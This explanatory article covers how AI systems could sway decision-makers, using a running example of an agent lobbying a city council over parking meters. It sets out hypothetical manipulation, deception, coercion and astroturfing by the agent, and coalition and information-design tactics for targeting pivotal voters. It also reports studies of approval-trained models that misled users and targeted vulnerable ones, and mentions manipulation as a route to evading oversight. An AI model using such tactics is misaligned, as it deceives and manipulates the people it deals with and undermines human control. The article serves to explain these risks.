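# How AI could use persuasion and alliances to influence human decision-makers

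## What counts as an AI gaining influence over a decision-maker?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system gains influence over decision-makers when they choose differently because of something the system did. Decision-makers are the people with the authority to settle an outcome, such as voters, lawmakers, regulators, managers, buyers and investors. AI systems can affect decisions they have no authority to make by writing letters, holding conversations and carrying out multi-step tasks.

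Suppose a nine-member city council is due to vote on a contract for new parking meters, and an AI agent is working to get it approved. The agent can send emails and publish posts, but it has no vote. It could write to an undecided member, Councillor Reyes, and argue that the meters will pay for themselves in four years. It could try to win her sympathy by helping her answer residents' letters for months, until voting against the contract feels like letting down a friend. Or, without trying to change her opinions, it could find allies, such as shopkeepers who want parking spaces to free up faster, and ask them to call her the night before the vote. The value of winning her vote depends on how the other eight members vote.

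A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is enough for it to answer questions and hold a conversation. The text it receives is called the prompt, and often includes standing instructions that the user never sees. An AI agent is a model that can also take actions over many steps, such as sending emails. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its instructions, which here might be the company that makes the meters. Post-training is further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves. Both prompts and post-training can make a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) prompted models to follow one of eight persuasion strategies. They also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen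 or more candidate replies would persuade the listener most, and sent that reply.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. The agent persuades Councillor Reyes if it sends her three suppliers' bids with the arithmetic laid out, and she checks it and agrees. Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. The agent manipulates her if it reminds her every evening how many of her letters it has answered, until she feels too guilty to vote no. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The agent deceives her if it tells her that the next town's meters paid for themselves when it knows they did not. Coercion means using threats that leave someone no real choice. The agent coerces her if it threatens to publish her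 medical records unless she votes yes, even if it makes the threat openly.

Simon (2026) separates persuasion from manipulation in this way in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Other writers use "persuasion" more broadly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat it as an umbrella term for both "rational persuasion" and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. The difference matters when reading experiments, because a "persuasive effect" usually shows only that people's views changed, not whether the means were fair.

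The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes problems with the three main ways philosophers have defined manipulation. Defining it as influence that escapes conscious attention excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice. Defining it as trickery excludes charm and peer pressure, and defining it as pressure short of coercion excludes misdirection. A definition could cover either trickery or pressure, but that leaves open why one word should apply to both. A definition that includes every non-rational influence would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suspects that no definition will capture manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues keep their distinction but admit that it is hard to sustain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's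 body in the same session.

Bringing in allies raises a separate difficulty, because the agent may change the councillor's vote without changing her beliefs. The Stanford entry discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man feigns a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. Councillor Reyes is in a similar position if she still thinks the meters are a bad idea but votes for them because forty shopkeepers rang. When the shopkeepers are real and know who approached them, this looks like ordinary lobbying, even if an AI found their phone numbers. When the agent has invented them, it is astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from many independent people. An early paper on AI-driven persuasion,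 Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), warned that automation would make astroturfing much cheaper. It also noted that the tactic works because people tend to conform to the views they see around them.

### A memo in which every sentence is true

These definitions are harder to apply to a message that is accurate but one-sided. Suppose the agent sends Councillor Reyes a one-page memo that begins with the revenue forecast, ends with the maintenance bill, and describes the expected loss of trade as "modest".

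Language models will slant a summary towards a goal they have been given, even without being told to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios in which an institution informs someone about a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. The study gave each model the same facts in the same order and asked for a summary to inform the decision. The standing instructions were either neutral or gave the model a role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, without saying how to reach it. Models given a goal still almost never left out adverse facts. Omitting one would have moved the selective omission score by 0.33, and no model's average moved by more than about 0.03. But they tended to put favourable facts earlier, and all 12 configurations tilted their wording towards the goal, for example by turning a maximum cost of $8,900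 into "just $8,900". The scores measure only the text, so we can't tell from them how many readers would decide differently.

Is the memo manipulation? *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, includes accurate quotations that a model takes out of context to serve its objective. Researchers at Google DeepMind went the other way. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their comparison group cards with one-sided information, so one-sidedness became the baseline from which they measured everything else. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises them, allow "lawful persuasion" that appeals to reason and emotion provided that it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. (The guidelines are non-binding, as the European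 Commission notes.)

The Commission's proviso seems the most useful of these. If Councillor Reyes knows that the memo comes from the meter company's agent, she can discount it as she would any sales pitch. But the same memo bypasses her judgement if she thinks the sender is a neutral assistant, because she then has no reason to look for the other side. Many of the JANUS summaries look bad on this test, since the request was for help with a decision, not a pitch.

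### Whose aim is it?

The simplest explanation for why the agent is after the contract is that its operator told it to get one. In that case, the AI is an instrument, and the intent belongs to a person or a company. The operator's instructions also affect the methods the AI uses. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such tactic. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did.

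An AI system can also sway people as a by-product of training to please them. Developers often post-train models on human approval, and a model can sometimes earn approval by misleading the person who gives it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a small shopping assistant before and after such training. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. The training reduced the accuracy of its statements more than that of its internal estimates of the truth. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. It learned to report that bookings had succeeded when they had failed. In therapy-style conversations,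 it learned to pick out vulnerable users and encourage their harmful habits while treating the rest properly, even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the users in the second were language models, but the results show how manipulation can arise without anyone asking for it.

Whether this counts as "intent" depends partly on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so raises its reward in training, though it may never act on that incentive. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the manipulation serves some objective.

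The remaining possibility is an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it and seeks human support for that aim. Burtell and Woodside raised a version of this worry in 2023, arguing that very persuasive systems could contribute to a loss of human control. People's beliefs might come to depend on the few who administer the systems, or might drift towards whatever the systems' incentives favour. They define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had never meant it to persuade anyone of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists manipulation among the ways AI systems might evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario.

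A single flattering note to Councillor Reyes will rarely reveal whether the company ordered it, approval training produced it, or the agent has plans of its own. The cause matters because the remedies differ. One can penalise an operator, change a training method, or restrict what an agent may do. The EU AI Act partly avoids the problem because its ban on manipulative techniques applies even where nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Practices unlikely to cause significant harm generally fall outside the ban. Where intent does matter, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing it from the designer, the product or the user, or else asking what effects were foreseeable.

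### How researchers measure influence

To find out whether an AI changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. The standard method is random assignment. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned participants to watch a video unrelated to politics, watch a human advocate argue for immigration, or discuss immigration with a chatbot. Because random assignment made the groups similar at the start, a difference between them at the end is good evidence of the chatbot's or the advocate's effect.

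Many studies report that difference in percentage points. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. If those who talked to the AI average 58 afterwards and the comparison group averages 48, the effect is 10 points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50, so the figure is not the share of people who switched sides. Relative figures can make a small difference look large. Models instructed to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction, but the effect rose by only 2.26 points, from 8.34 to 10.60.

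Some studies instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 30 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 4.5 points. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. If 20 people in 100 donate in the comparison group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a third donate after talking to the AI, the odds are 0.5 and the odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2, although the number of donors per 100 people has risen only from 20 to about 33.

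The choice of comparison group affects all of these numbers. An AI will look more persuasive compared with a chat about nothing in particular than with one-sided cards, which are somewhat persuasive themselves. In the health part of the DeepMind study, the model without explicit instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. It also helps to count manipulative tactics separately from their results. On public policy, the model that used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies did not have a significantly larger effect than the one that used them in 8.8%.

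The last distinction is between attitudes and behaviour, and it is probably the most important one for a council vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In their two studies, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, or about 13 and 20 more signers per hundred people. In the second study, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no evidence that the approaches that changed attitudes most also collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Of eight strategies, arguing from information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but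 the worst for getting signatures.

The petition study's participants were paid, and signing takes little effort. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measures a somewhat more demanding behaviour, donating real money, but that also differs considerably from an elected official's recorded vote. In an exploratory analysis from the petition study, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. If this holds outside paid surveys, the agent in the parking meter example would do better to send its arguments to Councillor Reyes and its requests for phone calls to residents who already supported the meters.

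## Why can a few allies decide an outcome?

A parking meter contract needs five votes on a nine-member council, so Councillor Reyes's vote decides the outcome only if the other eight members split four to four. A coalition is a group whose members act together to get an outcome that none could get alone, and its pivotal member is the one whose support turns it from losing to winning. An AI agent trying to get the contract approved can ignore most of the council if it can work out who is likely to be pivotal.

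### Three seats can be worth as much as 49

When members have different numbers of votes, those numbers are a poor guide to who can decide the outcome. Suppose three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 seats in a parliament, each votes as a bloc, and a bill needs 51 votes. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, since even the 48-seat and 3-seat parties have 51 votes together. The smallest party therefore has as much power over whether a bill passes as the largest. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) makes the same point with parties of 50, 50 and 20 seats.

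Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik put a number on this kind of power in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that the parties join a coalition one at a time in a random order. At some point the running total reaches the quota, and the party whose arrival takes it there is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index of party p is the share of all orderings in which p is pivotal:

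SS(p) = (number of orderings in which p is pivotal) ÷ n!

Here n is the number of parties, and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 is the number of possible orderings. Grouping the orderings by the set S of parties that joined before p gives an equivalent formula:

SS(p) = Σ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! ÷ n!

The sum runs over every losing coalition S that p would turn into a winning one, and |S| is the number of parties in S. For the 3-seat party, S can be the 49-seat party alone or the 48-seat party alone. Each contributes 1! × 1! ÷ 3!, or one sixth, so the index is one third. The other two parties have the same index, because the party that joins second is pivotal in all six orderings.

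If winning over each legislator takes the same effort, the smallest party offers the easiest way to gain control. An agent that already has the 49-seat party on its side could try to persuade 25 members of the 48-seat party, enough to carry an internal vote, or two members of the 3-seat party. But a small party that understands its position can demand as much for its support as a large one, so targeting it is easier only when the effort depends on the number of people to persuade.

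A party's power also depends on the exact quota. At 52 votes, the 48-seat and 3-seat parties can no longer win together, and the indices become two thirds for the largest party and one sixth for each of the others. At 53, the smallest party has no power.

The Shapley–Shubik index treats every ordering as equally likely, even though politics makes some alliances less likely than others. If the two big parties would never work together, every winning coalition includes the small one, and the index's figure of one third understates the small party's power. The Banzhaf index counts coalitions instead of orderings. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) defines it as the share of all 2ⁿ possible coalitions that win with a given member and would lose without it. In the three-party case it also gives every party the same power, but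 the two indices can differ widely. Suppose one investor holds 200 of a company's 1,000 shares and 800 people hold one each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the investor about 25% of the power. But if the small shareholders vote independently, as if tossing coins, about 400 of them will vote each way and the investor will decide almost every vote. The Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's actual influence in bodies like this, according to research by Leech cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund.

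### Nine councillors and a shared adviser

On a council without blocs, the question is how likely each member is to vote yes. If all nine members vote independently, each with probability p of supporting the proposal, the chance that at least five support it is a binomial sum:

P(pass) = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. At p = 0.40, the five terms are 0.167, 0.074, 0.021, 0.004 and 0.0003, and the proposal passes about 27% of the time. At p = 0.46, it passes about 40% of the time. So a rise of six percentage points in each member's support adds more than 13 points to the chance of passing. (These are probabilities of voting yes, not the shifts in average agreement that persuasion experiments usually report.)

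Winning one councillor completely does about as much. If one member is certain to vote yes and the other eight each have a 40% chance of doing so, the proposal passes 41% of the time. With two certain supporters it passes 58% of the time, and with three, 77%. These gains are large because the vote was already fairly close. Raising each member's chance of voting yes from 5% to 11% would lift the chance of passing only from about 0.003% to 0.14%.

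The calculation changes if the councillors all consult the same adviser. Suppose the adviser recommends a yes vote 40% of the time. Each councillor follows the recommendation with probability 0.50, and otherwise makes up her own mind and votes yes with probability 0.40. Each councillor still votes yes 40% of the time, so a survey of individual councillors would find nothing unusual, but their votes are now correlated. Each councillor's chance of voting yes is 0.70 when the adviser recommends yes and 0.20 when the adviser recommends no, so the proposal passes 90% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Overall, it passes about 37% of the time.

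An agent that controlled the adviser could therefore raise the chance of passing from 37% to 90% without speaking to a single councillor. The adviser could be a trusted official, or an AI model that all nine councillors use to summarise their papers. Experiments can measure how closely people follow such a model, but the councillors need not follow it blindly for it to have this large an effect.

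Shared advice also weakens one of the main arguments for deciding by majority. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that when voters judge independently and are each right more often than not, a majority vote among enough of them will almost certainly pick the better option. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) illustrates this with voters who are each right 55% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 55% of the time, however many voters there are.

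### How large should a coalition be?

An agent that has five votes might stop seeking more allies. The political scientist William Riker argued that coalitions should grow only large enough to win, an idea known as the size principle. His reasoning applies to zero-sum contests, in which the winners can only share what the losers give up. If a winning coalition on the council has $60,000 of road repairs to share, five members get $12,000 each but six get only $10,000 each, so the five have no reason to admit a sixth.

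The principle was disputed even within game theory. Robert Butterworth criticised it, and Shepsle's *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974) defended it using one theory of how such games end. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* credits Riker with powerful intuitions but finds mathematical limitations in his work.

In practice, a bare majority is also easy to break. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, modelled two rivals who compete for votes in turn, with the losing side getting a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. Under these conditions, a larger coalition can be cheaper. Suppose all nine councillors lean only slightly towards voting no. The meter company makes its offers first, and a competitor can then spend up to $10,000 on winning members back. If the company has recruited only five members, the competitor has to turn just one,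 so the company must offer each of the five $10,000, or $50,000 in all. If it has recruited all nine, the competitor has to turn five, so the company can hold them with $2,000 each, or $18,000 in all. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) later corrected an error in one of their propositions, but still concluded that minimal winning coalitions should be rare when rivals buy votes.

Riker's principle that a coalition should be just large enough to win seems to be the better guide when opponents can't respond. When they can, recruiting extra allies seems better. An AI agent that can send arguments with almost no effort has even less reason to stop at the minimum.

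### Trades, agendas and go-betweens

Allies don't have to agree on anything. Suppose that on a three-member committee, a new library is worth +5 to Councillor A and −2 to each of the others, and a swimming pool is worth +5 to Councillor B and −2 to each of the others. Each project loses two to one when the committee votes on it separately. If A and B promise to support each other's project, both pass. A and B each gain 3, and C loses 4. The trade benefits the group as a whole, but if each −2 were a −3, A and B would still gain 2 each while C lost 6, leaving the group worse off. An agent that knows what each member wants most could propose such a trade without changing anyone's opinion.

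The person who sets the agenda can sometimes choose the result. Suppose three councillors rank meters, permits and free parking as follows:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meters | Permits | Free parking |
| B | Permits | Free parking | Meters |
| C | Free parking | Meters | Permits |

Meters beat permits two to one, permits beat free parking, and free parking beats meters. Any of the three can win if the chair holds it back until the second vote. A chair who wants meters first has the council choose between permits and free parking. Permits win, and then lose to meters. Councillor B, who ranks permits first and meters last, can defeat this plan if she anticipates it. She can vote for free parking in the first round so that her second choice goes on to beat meters.

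Someone who links groups that don't talk to each other has another kind of power, known as brokerage. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, mapped marriage, business and other ties among 92 elite families in Renaissance Florence. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another or to the rest of the elite except through the Medici. On a scale where 1 means every connection runs through one family, the Medici's supporters scored 0.362 for marriage and 0.429 for economic ties, while their opponents, the oligarchs, scored 0.184 and 0.198. The Medici also kept the two kinds of tie separate, marrying into some of their supporters' families and doing business with others.

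In the final confrontation, Rinaldo Albizzi, the oligarchs' leader, told his supporters to bring their troops to a piazza and seize the government. Only some came, and while they consulted one another, others drifted away. The Medici side mobilised at once, although Cosimo de' Medici was in exile in Venice. The oligarchs had more connections with each other, but they had too many leaders of equal standing, each holding his own private conversations.

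This is one historical case, and the researchers knew how it ended. They also argue that the party formed around Cosimo without any planning on his part, and that he realised what it could do only later, during a war with Milan. Still, their map fits the loyalties well. Of the families it placed in the Medici's circle, 93% actively joined the party. An AI assistant that every councillor consults in private would be in a position somewhat similar to Cosimo's, at least until the councillors told each other what it had said.

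### Persuading a judge who knows what you are doing

A persuader can also gain by choosing what decision-makers find out, as the agent did with its one-sided memo. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that this can work even when the decision-maker knows exactly how and why the persuader chose the information, and updates her beliefs correctly using Bayes's rule.

In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth.

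The prosecutor does better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is:

P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows only 30% are guilty. Nobody has lied to her, but the investigation has left her no better off. She is right in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

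Under Bayes's rule, the judge's beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. Here, 60% of cases end at a 0.5 probability of guilt and 40% at zero, which averages 0.3. To maximize convictions, the prosecutor should raise the judge's belief only as far as her threshold for convicting. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore the prior probability divided by the threshold, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants, so a persuader can gain much less when the decision-maker is demanding.

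Language models can play the persuader in games based on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that stronger models gained more, though the listener was also a language model.

### One study, three different majorities

A persuader has more ways to succeed with several voters than with one, because any majority will do. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example that fits a three-member council. Suppose the meters will help one of three districts and harm the other two, and nobody knows which one will benefit. The councillor for that district gains 1.1, and each of the others loses 1. With no further information, each councillor expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If they all knew which district would benefit, the other two councillors would still vote the proposal down.

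Now suppose the mayor, who wants the meters, commissions a study that reveals only the identity of one district that will lose. The other two councillors each have an even chance of being the winner, so their expected gain is (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.05, and both vote yes. They form a majority whichever district the study identifies, so the proposal always passes. All three councillors are worse off on average than without the study, even though it was accurate and they responded to it sensibly.

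Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, this kind of influence never leaves a majority of voters better off on average, and it can leave a majority worse off even if all voters would agree once they knew the facts. Requiring unanimity protects voters because the persuader has to convince everyone at once, but it can also block good proposals. They also show that a politician can get the same result through an endorser who sees the facts privately and tells voters which coalition should approve. The ideal endorser favours the proposal less than the politician does but more than the voters do. An AI agent looking for allies might likewise do better to pass over its most enthusiastic supporters.

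In this model, voters learn only what the persuader's study reveals. Having their own information wouldn't necessarily protect them. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2021) studied large elections in which voters have private preferences and private information. They found that a persuader who adds information can still bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting that no voter has reason to depart from. Other equilibria may exist, so the result doesn't predict that the persuader will succeed.

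### What happens when the assumptions fail?

The prosecutor's result depends on knowing the judge's starting belief exactly. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. If the prosecutor designs the test for a guilt rate of 30% and the true rate is 25%, only about 44% of flagged defendants are guilty, and a judge who knows this acquits all of them. With a more cautious test that flags only a quarter of innocent defendants, 47.5% of defendants would be convicted at the expected guilt rate, and the judge would still convict those flagged as long as at least 20% of all defendants were guilty. Uncertainty therefore makes a careful persuader more honest, but the persuader can still gain from choosing the test. In a LessWrong post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases.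 That seems right, so the 60% shouldn't be treated as a prediction.

The model also assumes commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't hide or change the test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings, such as clinical trials that researchers must register in advance. A prosecutor who could invent results would report guilt every time, and the judge would ignore the reports. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models the cases in between, where a report is honest with some probability and otherwise says whatever the persuader likes. If reports are honest 80% of the time, the prosecutor can still get a 60% conviction rate by using a test that flags two sevenths of innocent defendants instead of three sevenths. But if reports are honest less than four sevenths of the time, the judge never convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader without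 commitment can never gain more than one who has it. However, this limit assumes a rational listener, and a persuader can gain much more by lying to a credulous one.

Counter-persuasion reduces the prosecutor's advantage the most. Suppose the defence can order a further test after the prosecutor's. Of the 60 flagged defendants, 30 are guilty. If the defence's test identifies one of the guilty, 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, which is less than half, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor's best response is an investigation that reveals the truth in every case, which brings the conviction rate back to 30%. This requires a rival who can run its own tests and has a reason to pay for them, and few people would pay for tests to contest a decision about parking meters.

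The arithmetic of close votes depends only on the voting rule and how likely each member is to vote yes, so it holds without these assumptions. But opponents can use it too. If the agent secures one of nine independent councillors and a rival secures another, the chance of passing is 29%, close to the original 27%. A shared adviser's support is much harder to offset. In the example where that support raised the chance of passing from 37% to 90%, a rival who secured three firm opponents would lower it to 42%, still above the original 37%.

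## How well does AI change people's minds?

In paid experiments, one text conversation with an AI typically moves average agreement with a political statement by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In direct comparisons, that is more than any group of human persuaders has managed. Even a few points of extra support per member can decide a close council vote. But most of the effect fades within months, and it is much smaller when the AI persuades by stealth.

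### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest set of experiments in *Science* in 2025. 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

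Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive, so being able to afford them may not bring much more influence. Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training could matter more. The study included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were thought to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Across everything they tried, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, compared with 27% for the best prompt.

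Some of these gains require few resources. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose among replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points for the big commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round had no detectable benefit.

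Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. This goes against the common fear that political advertisers can sway people by exploiting what they know about each one. However, the models had only each listener's initial rating, a short written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An agent that had answered Councillor Reyes's letters for months would have much more information about her, and the experiments didn't test how much that would help it persuade her.

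The researchers also estimated that using every method at once would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

### Can a chatbot change how people vote?

Opinions about candidates are often firmer than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people during three national election campaigns to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, in a study of more than 2,300 people, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the effects were about 10 points. PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*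 reports these figures.

The gap between countries may reflect how much voters already knew. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump by 2024. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, where opinions were probably less settled.

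Even the smaller American effect was roughly four times that of television advertisements from recent presidential elections, according to *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

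When the researchers asked people how they would vote that day, about one in 10 in Canada and Poland had switched to the chatbot's candidate, as had about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, gave these figures to the news agency AFP and added that saying how you would vote is not the same as voting (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He said about a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States, and about half in Britain. The figure for Britain in the *Science* paper is a little lower, at 36% to 42%.

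### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments show that AI can persuade, but not whether a skilled person could do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had AI models and people compete at the same task, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the main experiments, each participant rated a UK policy statement from 0 to 100. A website then matched them with an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation of up to ten turns, without telling them which it was. Afterwards, they rated the statement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the AI models to argue with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

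The researchers recruited progressively tougher human opponents for the AI. The first were ordinary people from a survey website, and the next were the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare. Another group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. All but the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

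| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved people about 13 points on average. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters, and the largest was 9.9 points. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

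The researchers also tested whether training could close the gap. They brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. Their effect was 9.7 points, the largest of any human group but still 4.1 points below the AI's. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

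The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. So the AI won because it could write much more, not because it made better use of each sentence than a well-prepared debater.

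This makes the restriction to text important. The debaters averaged about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think, and most people talk several times faster. The website also stopped them from pasting in prepared material or typing while they waited for a reply. A debater speaking in person would trail the AI by far fewer words and could also use tone and presence. An AI with a voice would have to slow down, since nobody can listen to 294 words in an instant. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and the paper notes that AI's lead may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. For Councillor Reyes, that would include most of the people who lobby her.

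In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. It is striking that a single 14-minute chat still had any effect after so long, but it would shift opinion by only about 2 points for a vote ten months away.

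### How do the models compare?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared chatbots using models released in 2025 with political advertisements, a comparison a campaign would want when choosing how to spend its money. In the first experiment, with 12,988 participants, chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, or against raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour. The table shows how many more people per 100 took the persuader's side than in the comparison group, so the figures aren't comparable with shifts in average agreement.

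| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Video of a human advocate | 13.5 | 5.9 |

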